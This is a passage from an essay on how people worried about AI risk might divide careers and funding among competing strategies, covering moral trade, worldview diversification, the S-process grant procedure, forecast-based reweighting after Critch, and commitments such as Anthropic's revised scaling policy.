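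Such a deal can still be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rina and Omar both want to publish an open letter. Rina is 90 percent sure that the letter would bring a treaty closer and 90 percent sure that a treaty would help. Omar gives each claim only 10 percent, so he expects the letter to delay a treaty that would do harm. If the two claims are independent, each of them thinks the letter has an 82 percent chance of being useful:

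Rina: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
Omar: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

But if Rina is right about the letter and Omar is right about treaties, the letter has only an 18 percent chance of being useful. It passes the no-betting condition even though its supporters agree for opposite reasons. Mongin's strict remedy would disregard their agreement. It would also disregard their approval of the job swap, because they rank the two bets differently. That seems too strict, since the swap doubles the work on both bets.

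Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the change whichever person's beliefs are used. This rules out deals that pass the no-betting condition only on odds that nobody holds. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and consider a joint investment. Abigail is certain of an outcome that pays her 3 and Bart nothing, and Bart is certain of one that pays him 3 and her nothing. The deal passes the no-betting condition because a third outcome, which both consider impossible, would pay them 4 each. Gilboa and colleagues defend allowing such deals because people who disagree may all be wrong. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the condition may be too narrow for people who do not have definite probabilities, as is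 true of many people's views about a treaty.

For Rina and Omar, the stricter test still isn't enough, because the open letter looks good on her odds and on his. The problem appears only when they combine her answer to one question with his answer to the other. Before making a deal, pessimists should therefore list the separate claims it depends on and check whether it still looks good under every combination of their answers. The job swap passes this check, unlike the letter.

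People making a trade also have to consider those outside it. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse by outsiders' standards, though he expects most trades to do more good than harm. For example, a halt campaign might win a church's support by promising to back a ban on embryo research. Both may be satisfied, but the ban would block the work of enhancement supporters who had no part in the talks.

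## Dividing money among evaluators who disagree

Unlike a person choosing a career, a funder can back several bets at once. Few funders know enough about treaties, genetics and AI companies to judge every applicant themselves, so they ask evaluators, who disagree. Funders then have to turn these conflicting opinions into one list of grants.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Worldview Diversification* how Open Philanthropy, the funder he co-founded (now Coefficient Giving), dealt with this problem. He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

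His main example compares campaigns against cages for hens with the best malaria charity. He estimates that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but they do no good if hens don't matter at all. Hardly any view in between makes the two about equally good, so one of them is probably a far better use of money.

Karnofsky has several reasons for spreading his foundation's money across worldviews, even though he wants it to aim for the most good on average, whatever the risk of achieving nothing. That aim seems to favor spending everything on the most promising worldview. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would ruin them, but he accepts that a foundation whose grants all fail suffers nothing like bankruptcy.

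One reason to divide the money is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guesses that for causes such as AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder is choosing between ten worldviews, and one looks five times as good as each of the others. Let X be the good that a tenth of the budget would do behind one of the other nine. Putting the whole budget behind the best worldview would do 2 × 5X = 10X, while dividing it equally would do 5X + 9X = 14X. If the same rule held at every scale, the best split would give the top worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or a little over half the budget, and would do 15.7X.

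The case for dividing the money is stronger if estimates of the worldviews' value could be badly wrong. Karnofsky imagines that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X and that another is worth nothing. An equal division always includes the exceptional one and does about 1,011X of good on average. The apparent favourite has only a one in ten chance of being the exception, so backing it alone does about 208X on average. The case for dividing assumes that the worldviews initially looked roughly comparable. If one seems thousands of times better than the rest, diminishing returns won't justify dividing the money equally.

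Karnofsky next treats worldviews as belonging to different people, whose values no evidence would change. He imagines them negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows how much money they will have. They might agree that whoever ends up far richer than the others will put some money into each person's favourite cause. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause loses about half of what it would have achieved, and the other causes gain far more than that.

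This suits a dispute over whether animals matter, but not one over whether Washington and Beijing will sign a treaty. Two pessimists who both want to prevent extinction share an aim, so the one who is wrong about the treaty would want the money allocated by the better estimate. The veil is relevant only where they also differ in values, for example over how bad a long halt would be for people alive today. A funder who splits money between pursuing a halt and influencing labs because evaluators disagree about the odds has to justify the split mainly by diminishing returns, or by Karnofsky's remaining argument, option value.

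Option value is the benefit of being able to change course later. A funder needs years to hire people who understand a field and to help its organisations grow, so even a sceptical funder has a good reason to keep a small halt programme. If a major government proposed a halt next year, a funder with nobody who understood inspections would lose months working out whom to pay. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, and much less benefit in adding more. Option value doesn't justify a large programme, and it matters less to someone who expects superintelligence before there is time to change course.

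Karnofsky also hoped that diversifying would make a funder's record easier to judge, since a funder who backs ten long shots can expect a success or two. This hardly helps with the three bets here. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, all three would fail 86 percent of the time, even if the funder had chosen them wisely. Karnofsky also thinks diversifying makes no sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year or less, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

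Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the organisation's current statement, puts moral disagreement first. It names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient thinks there may be no common scale on which to compare them, though it admits this is controversial. It therefore generally sets each worldview's share by how credible it finds that worldview overall. It has no precise formula and accepts that the result won't do the most good by any single standard. But a halt and lab influence both fall under catastrophic risk, so this argument helps little in dividing money between them.

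### Spreading money to avoid a large mistake

Some funders would spread their money even if returns never diminished, because they want to limit how wrong they can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar for the halt does between 0 and 6 units of good, a dollar for lab influence does between 0 and 4, and every value in each range is equally likely. The halt averages 3 units per dollar and lab influence 2, so a funder who maximises the average gives everything to the halt. If the halt then does no good and lab influence would have done 4 units per dollar, the funder has missed 4 units on every dollar.

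A more cautious funder could choose the halt's share, *x*, to minimize the largest possible miss. The miss is at most 4*x* if lab influence was the better choice and 6(1 − *x*) if the halt was. These limits are equal when *x* is 0.6, where the miss is at most 2.4 units per dollar. This rule gives each bet money in proportion to the most it could be worth.

Nobody knows the most a bet could be worth. If campaigners persuade the funder that the halt could be worth up to 12 rather than 6, its share of the money rises from 60 to 75 percent, even if nobody has learned anything about its likely value.

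Ordinary risk aversion is a weaker reason for the same policy, and it has odd results when the benefits go to other people. A sufficiently cautious donor would rather save one of two strangers for certain, picked by a coin toss, than take a 60 percent chance of saving both. Both strangers would prefer the gamble, because it gives each of them a 60 percent chance of living instead of 50.

This motive mostly disappears for alignment pessimists. If all that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, any funder who weighs outcomes by their probabilities wants the highest chance of avoiding it, however much they dislike risk. Such a funder should still spread money across bets when returns diminish, but risk aversion gives them no further reason to.

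### Budgets that cannot move

A funder who has decided to diversify may give each worldview the same amount every year. Nuño Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that this can leave every worldview worse off than it needs to be.

A hypothetical funder gives $10 million a year to work on the halt and $10 million a year to work on lab influence. In the first year, no government will discuss a halt, but AI companies have just opened their models to outside testers. In the second year, a government proposes treaty talks, and the companies end the testers' access. The table shows how much a small increase or decrease in funding would change progress.

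| | $1 million more or less for the halt | $1 million more or less for lab influence |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 units of halt progress | 6 units of lab progress |
| Second year | 6 units of halt progress | 2 units of lab progress |

By keeping to the budgets in the first year, the funder gives up 6 units of lab progress for 2 units of halt progress, which makes sense only if a unit of halt progress is worth at least three units of lab progress. In the second year, it gives up 6 units of halt progress for 2 units of lab progress, which makes sense only if a unit of halt progress is worth at most a third of a unit of lab progress. Nobody chose these exchange rates, and they contradict each other. If the funder had moved $1 million from the halt to lab influence in the first year and moved it back in the second, each bet would have gained 4 units.

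Both kinds of progress increase, however one is valued against the other, so even a funder who thinks they have no common scale should want the move. The hard part is foreseeing the second year during the first. Letting each budget save money would capture half the benefit, because the halt budget's manager could hold back $1 million for a year without asking anybody. But the lab budget's manager can't spend next year's money early unless somebody lends it.

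Open Philanthropy's scheme was less rigid than this. Sempere quotes its 2017 post, which planned separate "buckets" of money, each with its own standards for making a grant or saving for later. The post also proposed accepting a modest loss by one worldview's standards in return for an unusually large gain by another's. Sempere finds that inelegant, and would instead estimate what progress in one area is worth in terms of another, then move money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in every area and every year.

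He concedes that nobody can do this well now, because estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are very rudimentary. But he expects better ones to cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. His advice fits the three bets better than it fits hens and malaria, because pessimists have a common scale for the bets, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if they can only guess where each grant falls on it.

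### Bargains between budgets

The managers of separate budgets could also fix the problem by making deals, much as Rina and Omar did with their jobs. The halt's manager could make the move between the two years by lending $1 million when it is of little use for a halt and getting it back when it is very useful.

They could make a wager instead. Suppose both managers think treaty talks have a 50 percent chance of beginning in the coming year. They agree that the lab manager will pay the halt manager $1 million if talks begin, and that the halt manager will pay the lab manager $1 million if they don't. Each then has a 50 percent chance of gaining 6 units and a 50 percent chance of losing 2, for an average gain of 2. Unlike most wagers between donors, this one doesn't depend on disagreement about the odds. It works because each manager receives money when it can do the most for their safety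 bet.

A compromise needs a third project that both managers like, such as the tools for measuring how fast companies train their models. If both give the same amount and each extra dollar does as much good as the last, a manager gains when they think a dollar spent on the tools does more than half as much good as a dollar spent on their favourite project. Managers who disagree strongly seldom find a project that good. Each may still agree to drop grants the other thinks harmful. For instance, the lab manager could cancel a project that makes a company look safer than it is, in return for the halt manager cancelling advertisements that attack the company's safety staff.

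Loans and wagers both depend on somebody paying later, when they may think they could do more good by breaking the promise. A single foundation can enforce the deal because it holds the money, but separate donors would need a contract. Lending is also risky if the foundation sets budgets by how convincing it finds each worldview, because the borrower may do so well with the money that the foundation permanently cuts the lender's share.

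Sempere suspects that trading only covers up a deeper fault in worldview diversification. The exchange rate that comes out of a negotiation depends on who bargains harder, not on what either bet is worth. A funder might be happier with the result if they asked themselves directly how much they value each kind of progress. This argument is persuasive for one person dividing their own money, but it helps less when a funder relies on two evaluators and can't tell which of them is right.

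### Four ways to divide $6 million

Suppose such a funder has $6 million and two evaluators, Petra and Idris. It has received applications for a halt campaign, research on human enhancement, the measuring tools, and safety testing inside AI companies. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first, second and third million dollars would do in each project. The numbers are invented, and one unit is the same small increase in the chance of a good outcome as before.

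| | Petra's estimates | Idris's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Halt campaign | 10, 8, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Enhancement research | 7, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Measuring tools | 6, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 3 |
| Lab safety testing | 2, 1, 0 | 10, 8, 4 |

With fixed shares, the funder gives $2 million to each of the three bets. The tools get nothing because they serve both the halt and lab influence, so they belong to neither budget.

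To hold a majority vote, the funder needs a third evaluator, and happens to pick someone who agrees with Idris about everything. The three evaluators vote on where each successive million should go, and the other two outvote Petra every time.

The funder could also average Petra's and Idris's estimates and pay for the six grants of $1 million with the highest averages. The tools, the halt and lab testing would then get $2 million each. The first million averages 6 for all three, and the second averages 5 for the tools and 4.5 for the other two. Enhancement would get nothing, because its first million averages only 3.5.

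Finally, Petra and Idris could take turns, with each directing $3 million in total. Whoever's turn it is gives $1 million to the project they value most, given what each project has already received. Petra gives her first $2 million to the halt, and Idris gives his first $2 million to lab testing. Petra then gives her last million to enhancement, which she values at 7, and Idris gives his to the tools.

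| Procedure | Halt | Enhancement | Tools | Lab testing | Total by Petra's estimates | Total by Idris's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | $2m | $2m | 0 | $2m | 31 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | $3m | $3m | 17 | 36 |
| Averaged estimates | $2m | 0 | $2m | $2m | 32 | 32 |
| Taking turns | $2m | $1m | $1m | $2m | 34 | 27 |

Fixed shares do less good than either averaging or taking turns, whichever evaluator is right. They leave $1 million on enhancement, which Petra values at 3 and Idris at zero, though both would value the same money at 6 if it went to the tools. Averaging necessarily does the most good as measured by the average of the two sets of estimates. If Petra and Idris have the same goal and know equally much about every project, it is the best of the four methods. However, Idris may have rated enhancement at zero only because he knows nothing about genetics.

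### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate form of taking turns. It calls this the S-process, where S stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together. A round goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications. For each one they draw a curve showing how the value of a further dollar falls as the applicant receives more.
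2. They discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values each further dollar that this person directs.
4. Software uses all the curves to simulate how the money would be divided, and everyone can see what a change would do.
5. The funder makes final adjustments and decides whether to pay.

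The third step applies Karnofsky's diminishing-returns argument to people. A funder who trusts Petra more than Idris doesn't have to give her all the money, because her tenth-best grant may be worse than his best. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* explains that the process generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not.

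Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders in three groups advised Tallinn, the only funder. They recommended $34.33 million in grants, more than the $10–20 million the fund had expected. The six in the main group directed $14.97 million, the three asked to focus on freedom directed $13.99 million, and the three asked to focus on fairness directed $1.8 million.

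The remaining $3.58 million was allocated using a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The round therefore combined taking turns with averaging, and the two produced different grants. Only about a third of the grants listed included any money from the simulated average. FAR AI, a research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.561 million of its $1.607 million from the freedom group and nothing from the average, though most of the total was a promise to match other people's gifts.

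The average recommender may have valued the institute despite that zero. Once one group had given it $1.5 million, another dollar may have seemed less useful there than elsewhere. Two of the main group's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also work at the institute and may have stayed out of the decision. Still, a fund that relied only on the average might have given the institute much less.

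For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added fixed, separate shares of money for three themes, one of them human self-enhancement, and chose recommenders with relevant expertise for each. Applications to a theme don't compete with those in the main round. An enhancement project can therefore win money without convincing anyone who specialises in AI policy, but it can't draw on the main round's larger budget, even if it is the best project of the year.

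Lightcone Commons is a platform that opens the same process to many funders, who can choose whose evaluations to follow or pick grants themselves. It had decided its first round of grants by mid-November 2026. The platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, gives two rules. People fund what they value most, and when several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

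### How to game each procedure

Dominik Peters's *Economic Design for Effective Altruism* (2017) shows why donors who share the cost of a charity are tempted to lie about their preferences. Two donors have a dollar each, and three charities can each use at most one dollar. Both donors like charity A best, but the first would choose B next and the second would choose C. The fair split is for each to give 50 cents to A and 50 cents to their own second choice. But if the first donor pretends to prefer B to A, the second may fund all of A, leaving the first free to give a full dollar to B.

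Petra can use the same trick on Idris. Suppose the funder gives each of them another $1 million, and they split the cost of whatever both want. If both are honest, each pays $1 million towards the tools, and Idris has enough left for a third million of lab testing. If Petra claims that the tools are useless, Idris pays the full $2 million for them, and she spends the $1 million she saved on a third million for the halt. The total rises from 39 to 43 by her estimates and falls from 36 to 32 by his.

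Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, argues that this matters less than it might. He has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and he thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. Idris, for example, would have heard Petra praise the tools in earlier meetings. This safeguard is weaker among strangers, or when an evaluator keeps quiet about a shared favourite from the start. Peters notes that the standard mechanisms that make honesty everyone's best policy typically require destroying some of the money, which charity donors could hardly accept.

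Exaggeration gains nothing when people take turns. If Petra doubled all her estimates, her first choice would be the same and she would still have $3 million. But exaggeration is very effective when estimates are averaged. Petra can raise her estimate for enhancement from 7 to 10 and her estimate for the halt's second million from 8 to 9, which moves $1 million from lab testing to enhancement. The total then rises from 32 to 38 by her true estimates and falls from 32 to 24 by Idris's. Once Idris exaggerates too, the average no longer reflects what either of them believes.

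Whoever chooses the voters can decide the result of a vote. In the example, adding one evaluator who shared Idris's opinions took all the money from the halt. The S-process is also vulnerable to this, but less so. If the same three people took turns allocating $2 million each, the halt would keep its $2 million, but Petra would have nothing left for enhancement. A funder who notices that two recommenders always agree can give them a single share between them.

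Fixed shares reward people for relabelling their work. A team building the measuring tools could call them treaty inspection in a year when the halt budget has money left, and lab safety in another year. That may improve the result, since a good project would otherwise go unfunded. But the shares then no longer determine how the funder's money is divided, and the applicants who write the most flexible proposals benefit.

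Lightcone Commons evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for telling rich funders what they hope to hear.

### A bet that only one evaluator understands

Each procedure can also leave a bet underfunded without anyone trying to cheat. Enhancement got no money under averaging because Idris entered zeros for a subject he didn't know. If he had left the boxes empty, and the funder had used Petra's estimate alone, enhancement would have been the first grant on the list. Evaluators should therefore be able to answer "I don't know", and software should not count that answer as zero.

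Using only the expert's figure has the opposite risk, since people who choose to work on a bet tend to overestimate it. Taking turns limits the damage, because Petra has to pay for enhancement out of her own $3 million, which means giving up something else she values. The best argument for the S-process over an average is that a specialist can back an unpopular bet without persuading everyone, but only as far as their share of the money and their own priorities allow.

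It still requires a specialist with enough time. Mowshowitz reports that more than 200 applications remained in the fund's 2026 round after an initial filter. The fund expects recommenders to work about 30 hours, which would leave about nine minutes for each application. He often spent much longer and still felt short of time, and he thought the process was breaking down under the load. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators may ignore whatever they don't know, and he planned to skip most things outside his main interests. This lets him spend his time where his judgement is best, but nobody evaluates a bet that falls outside every evaluator's interests.

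Karnofsky's case for keeping somebody on each cause therefore applies as much to choosing evaluators as to making grants. A funder who takes all three bets seriously can check before a round begins that each bet has at least one evaluator who understands it. Paying a geneticist for a few weeks of reading would cost very little compared with a $20 million round.

The S-process is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because one enthusiast can fund a harmful project and nobody else can vote against it. Suppose Petra believes the second million for lab testing would help a company release a dangerous model, and she values it at −10. Idris still values it at 8, so the average is −1 and a funder using averages would refuse. When they take turns, Idris funds it anyway. Tallinn has the final say and could cancel such a grant, but only if somebody tells him about the danger. A funder using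 the S-process should ask evaluators to mark the grants they think would do harm, and compare everyone's estimates of those grants before any evaluator can fund them alone.

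## Changing the division as evidence comes in

After a group divides its people and money, it will keep learning about the bets. A government may propose a halt, or an AI company may release a model that failed the company's own safety tests. If the group decides how to respond only after such news arrives, each camp can argue that the news favours its own bet. The group can avoid much of this arguing by agreeing beforehand which events will lead it to move people and money, and how many people and how much money each event will move.

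### More weight for whoever predicted better

In this invented example, Ana and Ben jointly control $7 million and start with equal weight. Ben wants to spend it on the halt, and Ana wants to spend it on lab influence. Ben thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a major government will propose a halt by the end of 2027, and Ana thinks the chance is 5 percent.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how such weights should change. He imagined two parties with different beliefs and aims who must agree on a plan for a machine that will act for both. A fund or a committee could follow the same plan. He looked for Pareto-optimal plans, meaning those that nobody could change to help one party without hurting the other, when each party judges by their own beliefs. He proved that every such plan multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to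 what then happened. If a government proposes a halt, the calculation is

Ben: 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.150
Ana: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

Dividing each result by their sum, 0.175, gives Ben 86 percent of the weight and Ana 14 percent. If no government proposes a halt, the results are 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 for Ben and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for Ana. The same division then gives Ben 42 percent and Ana 58 percent.

The simplest way to apply this is to let each person direct a share of the money equal to their weight. Ben then directs $6 million if a government proposes a halt and about $3 million if none does. Strictly, Critch's weights determine how much each person's estimates count, not how much money each controls. Both methods give the same division if returns are logarithmic and each person sees value only in their own favourite bet. Otherwise, the shares only roughly match the division that Critch's weights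 would give.

Ana and Ben both accept the plan in advance because each expects their weight to grow. Ben expects to end up with 55 percent on average (0.30 × 86 + 0.70 × 42), and Ana expects the same for herself. They can't both average more than half, but each thinks the other will lose.

Critch's proof uses an imaginary decision-maker who believes that a coin toss has settled whose picture of the world is true and whose aims count. Equal weights correspond to a fair coin. The decision-maker never sees the result of the toss but can learn about it from events. A proposed halt is six times as likely in Ben's world as in Ana's, so after hearing of one, the decision-maker thinks the coin is six times as likely to have chosen Ben as Ana. Critch showed that a plan is Pareto-optimal for the two parties only if it is the best plan for this imaginary person.

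He uses a cake to show what people lose by keeping their weights fixed. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot that serves it, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights will always cut the cake in half, so each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

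The cake's colour has nothing to do with who should eat it, so this is a pure wager, which the no-betting condition would reject. Pessimists who share an aim have a better reason to use the rule, because their weights express how far the group trusts each member's understanding of the world, and a correct forecast about governments is some evidence of understanding them. For these pessimists, the rule is equivalent to averaging their odds linearly and then updating the average on the news. The weights change with the news, which avoids the timing problem that linear pooling has with fixed weights.

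### Why the loser may want to leave

Once a government has proposed a halt, Ana directs $1 million instead of $3.5 million. She may not think she was wrong, since events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen. But she now has a reason to take her half of the money and leave, if she can. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that contracts that settle such bets openly could attract both sides, but only if the parties still honour them after one side has lost.

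In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested how the losing side's prospects change. Their software agent crossed a simulated frozen lake on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed that every move would go as intended, while the second believed that one move in five would slip. In the first run, no move slipped. The agent set off towards the second party's goal, but turned towards the first party's after eight good moves in a row. Eight good moves are about six times as likely if moves never slip as they are if one in five does (1/0.8⁸ ≈ 6), so the evidence was about as strong as the proposal is for Ben. The researchers simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each position. The second party's expected reward, judged by its own beliefs, began to fall sharply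 only when the agent turned. A losing party may therefore have no complaint until it already wants to leave.

In the second run, the first move slipped. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and could never recover. A group should therefore bar forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. It could also guarantee everyone a minimum weight, perhaps 20 percent. If a government proposed a halt, Ana would then keep 20 percent instead of 14, which would give her more reason to stay. Ben's expected share would fall from 55 percent to about 54, so he should still accept the plan. Handing the money to a third party before the first result would also help.

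Critch lists several problems that his result leaves open. A plan that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Each person will want at least as much as they could get by acting alone. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana has evidence that Ben lacks, they should discuss it before they make forecasts, or Ben's weight may fall just because he hadn't heard it.

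People may also lie about their forecasts. If Ben knows Ana's forecast, he can raise his expected weight from 55.4 percent to 56.0 percent by reporting 21 percent instead of the 30 percent he believes. The gain is small, and it is harder to get if both write down their forecasts before seeing each other's.

### Writing tests

Groups can also agree on how to respond to an event without giving any probabilities. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) recommends this to AI developers and regulators, who can disagree about how soon a situation will arise as long as they agree on the safeguards it would require. Ana and Ben could agree to hire two specialists in treaty inspection if a government proposes a halt, since both would then want them.

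Critch's rule is useful when they would still disagree after the event. To apply it, a group could:

1. List events that the camps predict differently and that bear on which bet deserves more people.
2. Have each camp write down its probability for every event, separately, after sharing its evidence.
3. Set a date for each event and name someone outside both camps to decide whether it has happened.
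4. State what will move, such as a reserve of money and the next few hires.

The table gives four tests that follow from the events of 2026. The forecasts are invented. The last two columns show the weight a halt supporter would have after each test if both sides started that test with 50 percent.

| Test | Halt supporter's forecast | Lab supporter's forecast | Halt supporter's weight if it happens | If it doesn't |
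|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China announce talks on verifying limits on AI training by 31 December 2026 | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Outside evaluators confirm by 31 March 2027 that OpenAI has fixed the monitoring weaknesses they found in October | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| US and Chinese officials exchange methods for testing models before release by 30 June 2027 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |
| A leading AI company begins to hold back a finished model in 2027 and keeps it back for six months because of its own safety tests | 15% | 45% | 25% | 61% |

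The ratio between the two forecasts determines how much a result matters. If the December summit in Miami ends with no talks on verification, the halt supporter loses only two points, because both sides expected that outcome. Without written forecasts, lab supporters might present the lack of talks as proof that a halt is hopeless.

A few results can also change the weights a lot. If the first test happens and the second doesn't, the halt supporter's weight rises to 94 percent, because the first result was five times as likely on their forecasts as on the other side's, and the second was three times as likely. This assumes that the first result wouldn't have changed anyone's forecast for the second. Anyone whose forecast would have changed should revise their remaining forecasts before using them.

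A group shouldn't test a view on the evidence that formed it. Someone who came to trust OpenAI's safety staff because the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra can't also count the shelving as a successful prediction. The fourth test therefore concerns a model that a company has yet to hold back.

Written forecasts are more reliable than memory. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. The LessWrong page *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes his remarks and a reply from someone who was willing to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance. A dated forecast with a probability would have answered the question. Yudkowsky also asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things turn out, and not to treat a promise as evidence against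 it until the promise has been kept. Tests should therefore concern what a company or government has done by a certain date, not what it has announced it will do.

### A condition for leaving

An individual can set a test too. Carlsmith did this informally when he said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave Anthropic. The company's pledge to pause would have been a good subject for another test.

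From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards the company would need before its models reached each new level of capability, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Many people still took the pledge as binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

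Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less careful companies if it paused alone. It kept its existing safeguards, turned some stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He also describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a risk is low but nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than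 nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone in such a situation would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

Suppose that in 2024 an employee had written, "If Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause, I will leave within six months unless I can explain to two friends outside the company why I should stay." They would first have had to read the footnote and decide whether using it counted as withdrawal. In February 2026 they would have had to give reasons for staying, and their friends could have checked whether those reasons were new or already available in 2024. Given Karnofsky's grey zone, a condition that required proof of high risk might never have been met. The condition has to be in the employee's own words because the company can rewrite its policy, and Anthropic's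 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

The clause about explaining to friends allows that the change may have been right. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably have broken. They also thought the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A group whose own members decide whether a test has been met has a similar problem, so it needs an outside judge.

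In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush describes proposing such conditions at a party to an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable. The researcher expected people to copy out a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that employees publish a short statement every six months saying they had thought again and decided to stay or leave. His last suggestion was a private conversation at the same interval. The researcher feared an inquisition and had no good answer when Lovkush offered to hold the talks one to one, on the researcher's terms, but they parted without exchanging contact details.

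Employees lose a lot by resigning, even if they think it is right. Commenters on *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that those who resign give up stock options they haven't yet earned and lose all their bargaining power with the company. They would lose less bargaining power if they committed to act only when enough others did. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a public pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for a fixed number of months, which takes effect only if enough employees at every leading company sign. Those who sign don't have to resign. It suggests starting with a survey to find out whether anyone would sign.

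### Evidence that comes late and people who move slowly

The strongest evidence will arrive when the group has little left to decide. A working treaty would show that the halt was achievable, and an aligned superintelligence would show that lab influence could succeed. The tests in the table give earlier but weaker evidence, because talks about verification could go on for years without a treaty, and a company that holds back one model may release the next.

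Careers also change more slowly than budgets. Suppose that someone would be 25 percent more useful on another bet but would need a year of retraining first. With *T* years left before superintelligence, moving is worthwhile only if

1.25 × (*T* − 1) > *T*

which requires more than five years. Someone who expects superintelligence in three should stay where they are, even if a test has gone against their bet. A group should therefore move its reserve of money first, then its new recruits, and ask established people to move only when the evidence is strong and their skills transfer easily.

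The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made two large changes of direction. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 its leaders wrote that a research programme begun three years earlier had largely failed. In 2023, after two years of looking for better plans, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

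MIRI gave two main reasons for its shift toward policy work in its 2024 strategy update. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than they had foreseen. At one US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

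The change was slow and took a lot of effort. A member of MIRI's communications team told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that the shift was much of the reason 2024 had looked quieter from outside. At the end of that year MIRI had enough money for about two more years, so it could rebuild its staff without showing donors immediate results. One staff member dissented in the strategy update. They thought MIRI's comparative advantage beyond the short term was in research, and did not expect much success with regulation within one to three years. No government has proposed a halt since then, but this is little evidence against the judgment of MIRI's leaders, because they had also thought success very unlikely.

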